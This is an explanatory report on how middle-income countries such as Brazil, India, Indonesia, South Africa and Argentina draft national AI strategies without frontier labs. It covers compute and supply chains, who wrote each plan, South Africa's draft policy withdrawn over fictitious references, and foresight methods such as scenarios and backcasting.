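# How middle-income countries plan national AI strategy without frontier labs

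## What does planning for AI without a frontier lab involve?

A national AI strategy is a government document that sets aims, actions and usually money for artificial intelligence over several years. Most governments that write one have no frontier lab in their country. Frontier labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. More than 90% of frontier models come from companies in the United States or China, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Delivering AI Impact* (2026), a policy paper for governments of low- and middle-income countries. Other governments plan around products that foreign firms design, price and can often withdraw.

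Brazil, Argentina, India, Indonesia and South Africa are all middle-income countries in that position. The term "middle-income" comes from the World Bank, which classifies economies each July by gross national income per person, roughly residents' total annual income divided by the population. *World Bank income groups* (Our World in Data, 2026) lists the current lower-middle band as $1,176 to $4,635 and the upper-middle band as $4,636 to $14,375. These bands apply until the end of June 2027. India is a lower-middle-income country, and the other four are upper-middle-income. None of the five changed group in the July 2026 revision, according to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026).

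Income per person at the top of the middle-income range is about twelve times what it is at the bottom, and the upper-middle-income group includes China, which has frontier labs. High-income countries such as Canada and Italy face the same dependence as the five, but the five have less public money per person and, often, weaker data systems and electricity grids.

### Who uses AI and who produces it

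The World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025) reports that middle-income countries accounted for more than 40% of the world's traffic to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, in mid-2025. It lists Brazil, India, Indonesia and Viet Nam as the leaders among them, but not Argentina or South Africa.

These totals are larger for populous countries, and use per person shows a different pattern. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025) maps ChatGPT traffic for March 2024, when internet users in middle-income countries visited the site fewer than 0.4 times a month on average, against nearly three times in high-income countries. The gap may have narrowed since then. Traffic is also a crude measure, since a visit can mean one homework question or a day of programming. Together, the figures suggest that middle-income countries supply a large part of the audience for frontier AI,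 though the typical resident still uses it lightly.

Production is far more concentrated. Most compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, is in the United States. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that in May 2025 the United States held about three-quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters and China held 15%. (GPUs, or graphics processors, are the chips that train and run most AI models.) All other countries, including rich ones, held about a tenth. A newer estimate, which Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* dates to October 2026, is based on customs records of chip shipments. It found that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. This leaves a larger share for other countries, but the difference isn't evidence that they are catching up, because the first estimate measures clusters and the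 second measures shipments.

Ordinary data centres are spread a little more widely. According to the World Bank, high-income countries hosted 77% of co-location capacity in June 2025, upper-middle-income countries 18% and lower-middle-income countries 5%. Co-location centres rent space to several customers, so these figures exclude the sites that large cloud companies build for themselves. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual data survey by Stanford University's HAI institute, counts 197 data centres in Brazil and 153 in India, against 5,427 in the United States. Stanford HAI cautions that such counts ignore the size of the buildings and how much computing goes on inside them.

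Stanford HAI counts models using a list of "notable" ones that Epoch AI selects by hand for technical advance, historical importance or citations. Although this category is wider than the frontier, two countries released most of the models listed for 2025. American organisations released 50 and Chinese ones 30, compared with 5 from South Korea and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. The chart shows only selected places, so others may also have released notable models, but the full list for the year has only 95 entries.

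The World Bank reports that high-income countries account for 87% of notable AI models, which seems to leave 13% for the rest. China accounts for part of that 13%, so AI production figures for middle-income countries as a group overstate what the other hundred or so make.

### From chip to user

People in São Paulo or Jakarta get access to an AI model through a chain of separate businesses, and a government can do more at some points in that chain than at others.

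The chain starts with chips. Companies such as Nvidia design them, and TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, makes almost all of the leading ones. Two South Korean firms and one American firm lead in the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and other companies package and test the finished part. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and demand exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026). A government without a lab is mainly a customer here. It can buy chips or subsidise firms that buy them, but US export controls may limit what sellers can ship.

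Some countries take part in manufacture. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026), a University of Cambridge study, divides the supply chain into 137 elements and records which ones each country's firms supply and which are located in the country. Vietnamese firms supply one element, but four are located in Viet Nam, including chip assembly and testing. Swiss firms supply nine, but only one is located in Switzerland. Liu and Turobov add that neither kind of link alone gives the government control.

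Next, someone installs the chips in a data centre, which supplies cooling, fast connections between machines and a large amount of electricity. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI chips drew up to about 11.8 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and the data centres around them brought the total to 29.6. The host government has real influence at this stage because it grants building permits, decides who gets a grid connection first, sets taxes, and writes the rules on data entering and leaving the country.

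Lokshin (2026), in the World Bank working paper *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, modelled trade in computing services across 85 countries and concluded that credible institutions matter more than the price of electricity. Hardware makes up most of the cost of producing compute and sells at world prices, so that cost differs by only 12–20% between countries. Small frictions over regulation, finance or trust can cancel an advantage of that size. The model concerns exports, so its result does not cover governments that want domestic machines for their own tax or health records.

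A data centre's owner, the owner of its chips and the lab that uses them may be three different companies. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. A country can thus host a data centre that belongs to an American cloud company and runs models for customers on another continent, and its own researchers may have no access to the machines.

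Training comes third. In pre-training, developers feed the model an enormous quantity of text and other data, and the computer adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts that data well. The largest runs have used tens of trillions of tokens (fragments of words) and lasted more than 100 days. In post-training, developers refine the model on narrower material so that it follows instructions or handles a particular kind of task. The result is a file of parameters, also known as weights.

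A government can pay to train a model from scratch or to further train one that somebody else has published. It can also fund data and leave the training to others. Funding data may be the cheapest contribution with lasting value, because most training data is still in English and foreign labs have limited reason to collect court rulings in Portuguese or clinic notes in Zulu.

The last element is access, which takes two main forms. With a paid service, the weights stay on the developer's servers. The user's program sends a request over the internet and receives an answer, usually through an API (a connection that lets one program call another). The developer can change the model, raise the price or close the account. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone with enough hardware can download, run and adapt them. The developer cannot withdraw the weights once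 they are published, but the user has to find the computing power to run them.

Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models in 2025. Developers released 45 of them through an API, the most common form of release, and open weights without restrictions came second. Weights alone don't show how a model was trained, and developers released 80 of the 95 models without their training code, which makes it hard for outsiders to check how a model came to behave as it does.

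Governments at any income level have the most power over how AI is used, because the hospitals, banks and ministries that use it are inside their borders. A government can write conditions into public contracts, enforce data-protection and consumer law, and run published models on its own machines.

Liu and Turobov sort what governments do along the chain into six modes: they fund, restrict, monitor, require, facilitate or merely aspire, which means that they state a goal with no instrument behind it. The scheme is a useful tool for reading a strategy, since a page of aspirations and a page of funded purchases can look much alike. The Tony Blair Institute has the same problem in view when it warns leaders against strategies that have no connection to infrastructure, procurement or budgets. (The World Bank, for its part, offers governments a handbook on writing one.)

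In the 117 policy documents behind the Cambridge study, roughly a third of all references concern just four of the 137 elements: public subsidy, standards bodies, rules on where data is stored, and national datasets. A third of the elements receive no mention at all. Liu and Turobov treat this as a blind spot, which it is for a country that hosts chip packaging without noticing its value. The criticism is weaker for a country that buys finished servers. Its strategy can omit helium without much loss, though it should probably include the networking equipment that connects chips into a usable cluster.

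### The four decisions

A country without a frontier lab has to decide at least what compute to buy or attract, whether to build models, what to test and what to regulate.

Compute is the most expensive of these, and it ages quickly. Stanford HAI estimates that global AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that pace held, a public cluster equal to 1% of world capacity on its first day would be about 0.03% three years later. This is a strong argument against buying compute to keep up with the frontier, but a weaker one against buying a modest amount for a known purpose. The Tony Blair Institute recommends limited domestic capacity for sensitive work and regional or public–private arrangements for the rest. Attracting foreign data centres appears to cost the treasury less, but it leaves open who may use the machines and on what terms.

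Opinion is more sharply divided on whether to build models. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) takes a middle position. It argues that developing countries can benefit from AI without building giant all-purpose models, but that they have to adapt the tools they import to local languages and institutions. The World Bank wants them to do so without becoming more dependent on any single supplier.

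Those who favour building can point to small models that do well. Stanford HAI cites Olmo 3.1 Think, from the American non-profit Ai2, which has about 32 billion parameters, nearly 90 times fewer than Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Stanford HAI calls their results comparable on several benchmarks, but that description is generous for at least one of them, a 2025 high-school mathematics contest on which its chart shows Olmo 3 scoring 78.1% and Grok 4 scoring 92.7%. Both models have since been overtaken. The example supports the claim that a modest budget can produce a useful model, but it gives no reason to think that the same budget can produce a frontier model.

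The disagreement is largely about what a government wants the model for. Adapting an open-weight model may be enough if the aim is good performance in local languages. An adapted model can also keep working after a foreign supplier leaves, for as long as the copy remains good enough, but later models would depend on foreign companies continuing to publish weights.

Testing involves two jobs. The first is checking whether a system works where people will use it. The Tony Blair Institute cites a pneumonia-detection model trained on a single hospital's data that was 20% less accurate on patients from other health systems. Nobody in California is likely to run that check for a clinic in Durban, but the clinic has the patients and records needed for it. The second job is checking whether a frontier model has dangerous abilities, such as skill in cyberattacks. This requires scarce specialists and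 often the developer's cooperation, and developers disclose less than they used to. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the size of their leading models or training datasets.

A national law can reach companies that use AI within the country more easily than foreign developers. A bank that uses AI to judge loan applications has an office, a licence and a local regulator. The developer of the underlying model may have none of these in the country, in which case the state can influence it mainly by controlling access to its market. The Tony Blair Institute advises governments to work through sector regulators and warns against comprehensive laws and rules for technologies that nobody has yet deployed. Its paper has a foreword by the top civil servant in India's IT ministry and was published for an Indian summit on the practical benefits of AI, so its emphasis on adoption is unsurprising.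 The World Bank lists harms that support the case for acting earlier: biased systems in hiring, health care, lending and the courts, and sensitive records held by foreign providers. Sector regulators can deal with many of these. A general law is more useful for harms that fall between sectors or originate with a developer that no sector regulator supervises.

The four decisions constrain one another. A government that wants to train a model needs compute for months at a time. Testing open-weight models independently takes less compute, but still requires machines under the government's own control. A law that demands evidence of safety depends on an institution that can assess that evidence. All of this work requires the same few specialists, whom foreign companies also want to hire.

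## Who wrote the plans, and how?

The shortage of specialists matters even before a government buys any chips, because writing the strategy takes expertise. Line ministries (ministries responsible for one area of policy, such as science or communications) have done most of the writing, even though most of the five countries have a planning body, a public institution that prepares medium- or long-term national plans.

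### Brazil

In March 2024 President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva asked the National Science and Technology Council for an AI plan. The council brings together ministers, scientists, universities and industry. The Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation (MCTI) coordinated the work, which became the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan, or PBIA.

The Center for Management and Strategic Studies (CGEE), a non-profit organisation founded in 2001, supported the ministry. CGEE studies the future of science and technology and evaluates public programmes under a contract with the science ministry. It has no authority over other ministries. The Ministry of Planning and Budget handles general government planning and prepares the federal government's four-year plan.

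*Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial*, Valadares's slides from the science ministry, reports six workshops with 300 participants from 117 public, private and civil-society institutions. Council members sent in 22 documents containing 289 proposals, and the ministry held more than 30 meetings with individual institutions. A working group of ministries, industry and academics then combined the material.

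Valadares calls this process highly participatory. It was broad for a plan written in about four months, but the participants came mainly from organisations that already had a role in science or technology policy. At the council's meeting in July, the president's general secretariat offered the government's online participation platform for later use, which suggests that the wider public had not yet commented there. The number of proposals also does not show how many of them changed the plan.

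The minutes of that meeting, MCTI's *Ata da Reunião Ordinária do Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia* (2024), are more useful here because they record requests made a week before the plan's launch. On 23 July 2024 the science minister, Luciana Santos, presented a version with 62 actions in five areas. Valadares's later slides list 54 actions, plus 31 short-term projects. The fifth area changed from "Regulation and Governance of AI" to support for the regulatory process. The new title is less ambitious, probably because Congress was already working on an AI bill.

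Some objections had an effect. The planning ministry and an association of community universities both disliked the label "pilot actions", and Valadares's slides no longer use it. Two council members argued against creating a high-level council for AI when the science council already existed. In the arrangement Valadares describes, a working group reports each year to the science council and to an existing committee on digital transformation. Two other requests from the community universities failed. They wanted the area on business innovation renamed, since innovation also happens outside companies, but the slides keep the old title. They also wanted the plan to mention partner countries other than Spain and China, or none at all, but the slides name only those two as partners in developing processors.

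The planning ministry's representative also asked for realistic actions, clear goals and budget details. The request was sensible, since the ministry would have to fit the plan into the federal budget. But neither the planning ministry nor CGEE is among the 15 members of the group that monitors the plan. The science ministry coordinates the group, whose members include the finance ministry, the president's chief of staff and the national development bank.

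Lula received the plan at a national science conference at the end of July 2024. The final text came out in June 2025, according to IIA-LNCC's *Final Version* (2025), a notice from the AI institute at Brazil's national scientific computing laboratory. By then the plan was well into the second of its five years.

### India

India comes closest to having a planning body in charge. NITI Aayog, chaired by the prime minister, replaced the Planning Commission in 2015. It advises the central government and works with the states but, unlike the commission, doesn't distribute money to them.

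In the February 2018 budget speech, India's finance minister gave NITI Aayog the job of starting a national AI programme. NITI Aayog published the *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* as a discussion paper that June. The paper named health care, agriculture, education, cities and transport as the areas where AI could do the most good.

NITI Aayog also wanted a programme to go with the paper, including a public computing facility, but the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology had its own proposal. In 2019 the government set up a committee under the Principal Scientific Adviser to sort out who would do what. The adviser's office was a natural choice because it advises the prime minister and the Cabinet on science and technology and coordinates work across ministries.

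India's electronics ministry ended up in charge of the central government's AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission. Expert groups the ministry convened published proposals in October 2023, and the Cabinet approved the mission in March 2024. It covers compute, data, models, skills and AI safety. A division of a company under the ministry runs the mission.

An advisory group under India's Principal Scientific Adviser oversaw work on the country's AI governance guidelines. A subcommittee published a report for comment in January 2025 and received more than 2,500 submissions. A drafting committee led by Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, prepared the final text, which the electronics ministry released in November 2025.

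NITI Aayog's early paper gave later officials a list of themes and a vocabulary, but lasting control of the programme went to the ministry with the budget and staff to run it. NITI Aayog has continued to publish on AI, including 2025 studies of jobs and economic growth.

### Indonesia

BPPT, a state agency for applied technology, led the work on Indonesia's first AI strategy, which covers 2020–2045, and launched it in August 2020. Azhar's *Indonesia unveils national AI roadmap* credits the strategy to KORIKA, a body of scientists, technical experts and business leaders that promotes cooperation on AI. But KORIKA took shape after the launch, with BPPT's former head in charge, to help carry out the strategy. The government has since merged BPPT into its national research agency.

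The strategy appeared two years before ChatGPT, and Azhar reports that it struggled to keep up with generative AI. The Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs then took over AI strategy. In August 2025 it launched a white paper on a national AI roadmap, which it attributes to a task force of 443 people from government, universities, industry, civil society and the media.

A group of 443 can hardly write a text together, though it can comment on one, so a smaller team must have done most of the drafting, with some help from outsiders. VOI's *Komdigi Prepares Presidential Decree For More Binding AI Regulations* reports that the deputy minister, Nezar Patria, named two of these outsiders: the Japan International Cooperation Agency (JICA), Japan's aid agency, and Boston Consulting Group, an American management consultancy. Patria did not say which parts they worked on or who paid. They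 may have drafted whole chapters or only supplied comparisons with other countries.

Bappenas, the national development planning ministry, had a less direct role. It prepares Indonesia's twenty-year and five-year development plans, and other ministries are supposed to fit their own plans to these. Azhar describes the roadmap as closely aligned with the national development agenda and as serving "Golden Indonesia 2045", the vision of the current twenty-year plan. Azhar and VOI both attribute the roadmap to the digital ministry, and neither mentions Bappenas as a drafter.

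The digital ministry has chosen to make the roadmap a Presidential Regulation, which it cannot issue alone; the president issues it, without a vote in parliament. Juwita (2025), in *AI rules pushed to 2026 as govt charts next move*, reported that the ministry had finished its draft in August and sent it to the State Secretariat, and that the Law Ministry was checking it against other regulations. The target had slipped from mid-2025 to October and then to early 2026. Juwita also wrote that the document was not yet public, although the ministry had circulated a white paper for consultation in August. The public probably saw the white paper but not the legal text based on it.

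Once the roadmap is in force, each ministry will have to write AI guidelines for its own sector. The digital minister, Meutya Hafid, said that a central argument during drafting was over what to regulate first, and that the government settled on ethics, safety and security.

### South Africa

South Africa's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies spent well over a year preparing an AI policy and withdrew it after 16 days.

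South Africa's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies developed its *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) from a shorter framework from August 2024, on which it received 32 submissions. It consulted other departments through the Cabinet's clusters, which group ministries with related work, and used a report from the Presidential Commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution, an advisory body on digital technology. The department also says it consulted universities, industry, civil society and grassroots movements, but its summary of the process gives no figures for these.

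The law firm Baker McKenzie's client note *South African AI policy moves towards approval* (2026) reports that the draft had entered the Cabinet approval process by February 2026. The Cabinet approved it for public comment on 25 March, in a decision combined with a special sitting on 1 April. The department published it in the Government Gazette on 10 April and invited comments until 10 June. An explanatory note called the text a work in progress. Its timetable was already out of date, since it scheduled the policy to be completed in the 2025/26 financial year, which had ended on 31 March.

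On 24 April the organisation Article One wrote to the minister, Solly Malatsi, about problems in the draft. The next day the news site News24 reported that some of the draft's sources did not exist. Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* reports at least six fictitious sources among the 67 references in the 86-page document. DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa's Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) puts the share at 10% or more. Six out of 67 is 9%, so the law firm either rounded up or knew of at least one more.

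Malatsi withdrew the draft on 26 April and said the failure had "compromised the integrity and credibility" of the policy (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026). He said the "most plausible explanation" was that somebody had included AI-generated citations without checking them (Reuters, *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources*, 2026).

The formal steps took longer. According to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026), the government announced on 5 June that the Cabinet had approved withdrawing the draft so that it could be reworked. ITWeb reported that a notice in the Gazette of 12 June then withdrew the whole draft. That was two days after the original deadline for comments.

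#### How the references got through

Malatsi and senior officials explained themselves to a parliamentary committee on 26 May. Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, the department's director-general, said the references came from a Chilean document, which staff had translated from Spanish and used as background. When the committee's chair asked whether the fictitious entries had come from the Chilean text, Jordan-Dyani did not confirm this, citing the continuing investigation. Jordan-Dyani also said two suspended officials had acknowledged using ChatGPT to edit the draft, which they had not disclosed during drafting.

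These explanations are hard to reconcile. The invented sources may already have been in the Chilean document, or a chatbot may have produced them during translation or editing, in which case the Chilean document may have been sound. The difference matters for the investigation, but much less for explaining how the draft reached the Gazette, because anyone who had looked up the 67 references would have found the problem either way. According to ITWeb, Malatsi admitted to MPs that nobody at the ministry had verified each reference.

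MPs were unhappy with the hearing. They said the department had talked about remedies but had said too little about what had happened, and some worried that the two officials would become scapegoats for a failure of oversight. That worry was reasonable, since the draft had passed through several stages of review and approval. Malatsi conceded that the department had a problem with its systems as well as its people.

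The department's response is a set of internal rules on disclosing AI use, checking AI output and deciding who is accountable. Checking would have helped most here, because staff can only disclose AI use they know about, and an official who copies a false reference from a foreign government's document may not know that AI was involved.

When asked whether the government had the capability to lead policy in such a fast-moving field, Malatsi replied, "The truth of the matter is we don't." His answer was unusually frank for a minister, and the lack of capability he admitted probably explains the episode better than ChatGPT does.

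#### What has replaced the draft

Malatsi has appointed an unpaid seven-member expert panel under Benjamin Rosman, a professor at the University of the Witwatersrand. *Government sets target for ‘revised’ AI policy* (Mzekandaba, 2026) lists specialists in AI, law and cybersecurity on the panel, along with Tshepo Feela, a commissioner at South Africa's National Planning Commission. The commission advises the president's office on long-term goals and wrote the *National Development Plan 2030*, which the withdrawn draft refers to.

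The panel can assess the old draft's positions, recommend real sources to replace the false ones and answer the minister's questions. At the end, it gives an opinion on whether the new text reflects its advice. It cannot write the policy itself. The department does that, and also supplies the document that sets the panel's priorities and policy direction. The Academy of Science of South Africa (ASSAf, 2026) called for more expert oversight, scientific rigour and transparency in AI governance. An advisory panel partly meets the call for expert oversight, provided that the minister listens to it.

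Malatsi told MPs in May that few people had contested much of the policy's substance before the references came to light. By then, the public had had only two weeks to read it. DLA Piper argued that correcting the references would not be enough because the draft had other weaknesses, such as an insurance "superfund" with no stated source of money.

The rewrite is running late. In May the department planned to send the new draft to the Cabinet by November and publish it for comment in January 2027. *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026) reported in September that Malatsi was promising it to the Cabinet by the end of the financial year in March 2027. Public comment will come only after that, according to *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (van Rooyen, 2026). When MPs asked about progress in late November, the officials rewriting the draft said they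 had no mandate to brief them. TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026) also reports that the committee was weighing a proposal for a separate AI Act. As of 24 November 2026, South Africa had a panel and a timetable for replacing the withdrawn draft, but had not published a new text.

### Argentina

Argentina's national AI plan failed because the government changed. Mauricio Macri's government published the ten-year plan, led by the science secretariat, in 2019. Macri lost the election that October, and Alberto Fernández's government did not carry the plan out.

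Fernández's officials took smaller steps. In June 2023 the office responsible for public-sector technology issued recommendations on trustworthy AI, and in September the government created a round table of ministries on the subject. The Economic and Social Council, which Fernández set up in 2021 to discuss long-term goals with business, unions and academics, came closest to being a planning body in those years, but it did not produce a successor to the 2019 plan.

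Javier Milei became president of Argentina in December 2023 and abolished the science ministry. Its work passed to a secretariat for innovation, science and technology under the chief of the Cabinet. Other offices have shaped AI policy at least as much. The economy ministry administers RIGI, a 2024 incentive regime for large investments that could cover data centres. Demian Reidel, a physicist who led the president's council of economic advisers, promoted the country abroad as a site for AI companies. In December 2024 he and Milei presented a nuclear energy plan, and one of its main justifications was AI's demand for electricity. The security ministry set up a unit in July 2024 to apply AI to policing.

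Milei's government had not published a national AI strategy to replace the 2019 plan by the end of 2025. Its AI policy was a fairly consistent effort to attract private investment, but an outsider has to piece that together from decrees, speeches and announcements by several offices. This makes it hard to say who is responsible when a promised project fails to appear.

### Do planning bodies steer AI policy?

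Planning bodies do little steering, if steering means writing the strategy or controlling its money. NITI Aayog is the only one that wrote a national AI strategy, and it lost the programme that followed. South Africa's planning commission has one commissioner on an advisory panel, and Brazil's planning ministry got a label changed.

Planning bodies more plausibly influenced the AI plans through the general goals they set. Indonesian officials justify the AI roadmap by citing the country's twenty-year plan, and Brazil's planning ministry told the science council that AI was already a priority in the four-year plan. It is hard to know how much weight to give this, because goals such as growth, inclusion and better public services are broad enough to fit almost any AI project. A ministry can cite them without changing what it meant to do. It would be much stronger evidence if a planning body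 had stopped a project or moved money between projects, but the drafting histories of these plans contain no clear example.

Presidents and cabinets matter most at the start, when a plan is commissioned, and at the end, when it is approved. Lula commissioned Brazil's plan, India's Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, and Indonesia's roadmap needs the president's signature. In Argentina, a new president dropped a plan without formally cancelling it. A cabinet can also approve a plan without controlling its content. South Africa's Cabinet approved a policy whose references nobody had checked, which suggests that ministers relied on the department for the details.

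The case for consultants rests mainly on Indonesia, where a deputy minister named one firm and did not describe its work. That is too little to show that consultants steer policy, even in Indonesia. It is also too little to rule it out elsewhere, because governments do not always disclose who helps them to write. (South Africa's minister did not know that a chatbot had.)

Line ministries have the most influence over the text of the plans, within limits that presidents and cabinets set. Their responsibilities probably affect what they write. Brazil's science ministry put research infrastructure first and proposed a supercomputer, while Argentina's economy ministry treats AI largely as a matter of investment. A planning body might have weighed such projects against schools or roads, but it would have needed technical staff that many planning bodies lack.

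The table gives the position at the latest date for which each status is clear.

| Country | Lead body | Document | Period covered | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Science ministry (MCTI) | Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan (PBIA) | 2024–2028 | Final text published by June 2025 |
| India | NITI Aayog | National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence | No fixed period | Discussion paper of June 2018; the electronics ministry now leads |
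| India | Electronics ministry | IndiaAI Mission | Five years from 2024 | Approved by the Cabinet in March 2024 |
| Indonesia | BPPT, a state technology agency | National AI strategy | 2020–2045 | Published in August 2020; the roadmap builds on it |
| Indonesia | Digital ministry | National AI roadmap | 2025–2045 | Under legal review in October 2025, with issue then planned for early 2026 |
| South Africa | Communications and digital technologies department | Draft national AI policy | 2025/26–2027/28 | Withdrawn in 2026; as of October 2026, new draft due at the Cabinet by March 2027 |
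| Argentina | Science secretariat | National AI plan | Ten years from 2020 | Never carried out; no replacement by the end of 2025 |

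## How far ahead do the plans look?

Indonesia's national AI strategy runs for 25 years, Brazil's plan runs for five, and South Africa's withdrawn policy would have covered three. A plan can cover a long period without anyone having studied what might happen during it. Governments that do study this use foresight, the structured study of possible futures to inform present decisions. Foresight overlaps with forecasting, in which people estimate what will happen and how likely it is, but some foresight methods involve no prediction.

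### Four foresight methods

Horizon scanning is a search for early signs of change. A team picks sources to watch, such as research papers, patents and foreign laws, and notes anything that doesn't fit current expectations. It then sorts these signals by how much they could matter and how soon. The scan can affect policy only if the team passes the important signals to an official who can act on them.

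A Delphi survey collects expert estimates in repeated, anonymous rounds. Organisers might ask 30 specialists when an AI system will be able to run a hospital's appointments without supervision. They send everyone the median answer, the spread and the reasons people gave, and each expert can then revise their estimate. The rounds stop when the answers settle. Anonymity makes it easier for a junior researcher to disagree with a famous one, but it can't correct a mistaken assumption that the whole panel shares.

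Scenarios describe several different futures in enough detail to test a decision against each one. Their writers don't have to believe any of them is likely.

Backcasting starts from a chosen future and works back to the present. If a government wants every public clinic to have a tested diagnostic tool by 2035, its planners ask what must be in place by 2033, then by 2030, and finally what to fund next year. "Golden Indonesia 2045" and India's goal of becoming a developed country by 2047 could serve as end points for backcasting, but someone would have to work out the dated steps in between.

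### A worked scenario: buying a supercomputer

Suppose a middle-income country's science ministry wants a 10-megawatt AI supercomputer to use from 2028 to 2032. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a data centre a hundred times that size costs $38 billion up front. At the same rate, the ministry would pay about $380 million, though a small buyer would probably pay more per chip. Servers, the part that ages fastest, make up 60% of the total cost of owning the large centre.

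The planners first list their options: buy the whole machine, rent computing power abroad, or buy a quarter of the machine now and rent the rest. They then list what could change the outcome and choose the two uncertainties that matter most, which here are whether foreign suppliers keep serving the country and how quickly rented AI gets cheaper. Supply is a current concern because Nvidia stopped shipping AI chips to Indonesia and three of its neighbours in November 2026, after the United States tightened its restrictions, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a news digest.

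Combining the two uncertainties gives four futures, and the planners test every option in each.

| Future | Buy it all now | Rent only | Buy a quarter, rent the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers stay, prices fall fast | Overpays for capacity that soon looks small | Cheapest | Small loss |
| Suppliers stay, prices fall slowly | Good value if researchers keep it busy | Expensive over five years | Ministry can expand later |
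| Suppliers leave, prices fall fast elsewhere | Keeps working but falls behind | Loses access | Essential work continues |
| Suppliers leave, prices fall slowly | Best result | Loses access | Essential work continues, but expansion is blocked |

The last step is to look for an option that is tolerable in all four futures and agree on what would change the decision, such as a new export rule or a long queue for the small machine. The mixed option does best on this test, partly because the planners designed it as a compromise. The table has no probabilities, and a finance ministry would want some before spending $380 million on protection against losing access.

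A third uncertainty, what AI will be able to do by 2030, might matter more than either of these. If open-weight models could do the work of skilled researchers, every chip in the country, including the old ones, would be more useful than it is today. Planners who assume AI will remain roughly what it is now would miss this possibility.

### How much foresight goes into national strategies?

Azin and Zandhessami (2025), in *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies*, looked for foresight methods in strategies from an OECD database. They describe the sample as 15–20 strategies and list 20, including India's from 2018 and Brazil's from 2021. Indonesia, South Africa and Argentina are not on the list.

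Two coders read each strategy and its related action plans and budgets. They recorded which of 12 objectives, eight foresight methods and 10 policy instruments it contained, then scored the connection between each pair of items from 0 to 3. A pair scored 0 if either item was missing, 1 if both merely appeared in the same document, and 3 if the text explained how they were connected.

Expert panels appeared in 80% of the strategies, horizon scanning in 65%, scenarios in 55% and Delphi surveys in 25%. Technology roadmaps were strongly linked to funding, and participatory methods, such as public workshops, were weakly linked to regulation. This suggests that governments use foresight more readily to decide what to fund than what to restrict.

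The percentages probably overstate how much foresight took place. The coders also counted techniques that a document applied without naming, and an ordinary advisory committee can look a lot like an expert panel. The fairly good agreement between the two coders shows only that they read the documents in the same way. Azin and Zandhessami acknowledge that official documents may not reflect what governments do.

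The paper also relies on a database, which can include out-of-date documents. Brazil had already launched a new plan when the researchers collected their data in January 2025, and India's 2018 text was a discussion paper. The findings are also inconsistent, since the paper reports weak links between ethical goals and participatory foresight, then later reports strong ones. The shares it reports give a rough picture of what governments write down, but its finer comparisons between countries need more caution.

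Official guidance gives foresight little room. Bjurman Bergman and Appaya (2025), in *Devising a Strategic Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, the World Bank's handbook for policymakers, divide the work into seven steps:

1. Choose a responsible government body and a team.
2. Map existing policies, interested groups and the state of computing, data and skills.
3. Set objectives and a vision.
4. Choose priority sectors and uses of AI.
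5. Find gaps in policy and define specific actions.
6. Assign responsibilities and indicators, and plan how to inform the public.
7. Adopt the strategy, monitor it and adjust it.

Governments usually take eight to ten months over this, according to the handbook. None of the activities listed under the seven steps is a foresight exercise. The closest is in the last step, where officials check whether the strategy's original assumptions still hold. That is useful, but it comes after the government has chosen its objectives and actions.

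### Scenario games and technology observatories

For *Shaping Power* (2025), the Indian advisory firm Kubernein Initiative ran scenario exercises on five countries, including India and Indonesia. It held more than 65 online interviews about a fictional case in which interference with undersea cables caused large internet failures. It used the results to design a one-day game in Mumbai with two more scenarios, one set in 2025 about an AI-driven failure of payment systems and one set in 2030 about the use of AI infrastructure as geopolitical leverage.

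Participants in the game first played experts in AI or geopolitics and then represented countries, so they had to weigh their technical advice against national interests. One question that came up was whether a smaller state should insist on sovereignty or accept deeper dependence on foreign technology. This is close to the choice in the supercomputer example, but participants explored it through negotiation instead of a table.

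Both scenarios begin with a failure or a threat to access rather than a jump in what AI can do. The technology experts the firm consulted also played down AI's present potential. Kubernein Initiative itself expects AI systems to remain, in a phrase it quotes, "special-purpose devices that support humans in specific, complex tasks". That description was already doubtful for general-purpose models in 2025, and it fits the AI agents of late 2026 even less well.

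In Brazil, CGEE, the centre that supported the science ministry's work on the national plan, runs an observatory of digital technologies. It produces indicators, studies of scientific publications, maps of laboratories and technical reports. A CGEE director presented the results to the Senate in October 2025, in slides titled *O Ecossistema Brasileiro de Ciência, Tecnologia e Inovação em Inteligência Artificial* (Penna, 2025). The slides show 144 research units working on AI and place Brazil 15th in the world for scientific output on AI, with 1.6% of the total. They also list weaknesses and threats, including the loss of AI specialists to other countries and dependence on foreign hardware.

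All of this is useful to a planner, but most of it describes the present. The slide on "future directions" sets out an ambition to lead Latin American research, then deepen expertise in particular sectors, and then gain global influence, but it gives no dates or alternative paths. A foresight study would also have covered what Brazil should do if its researchers keep leaving.

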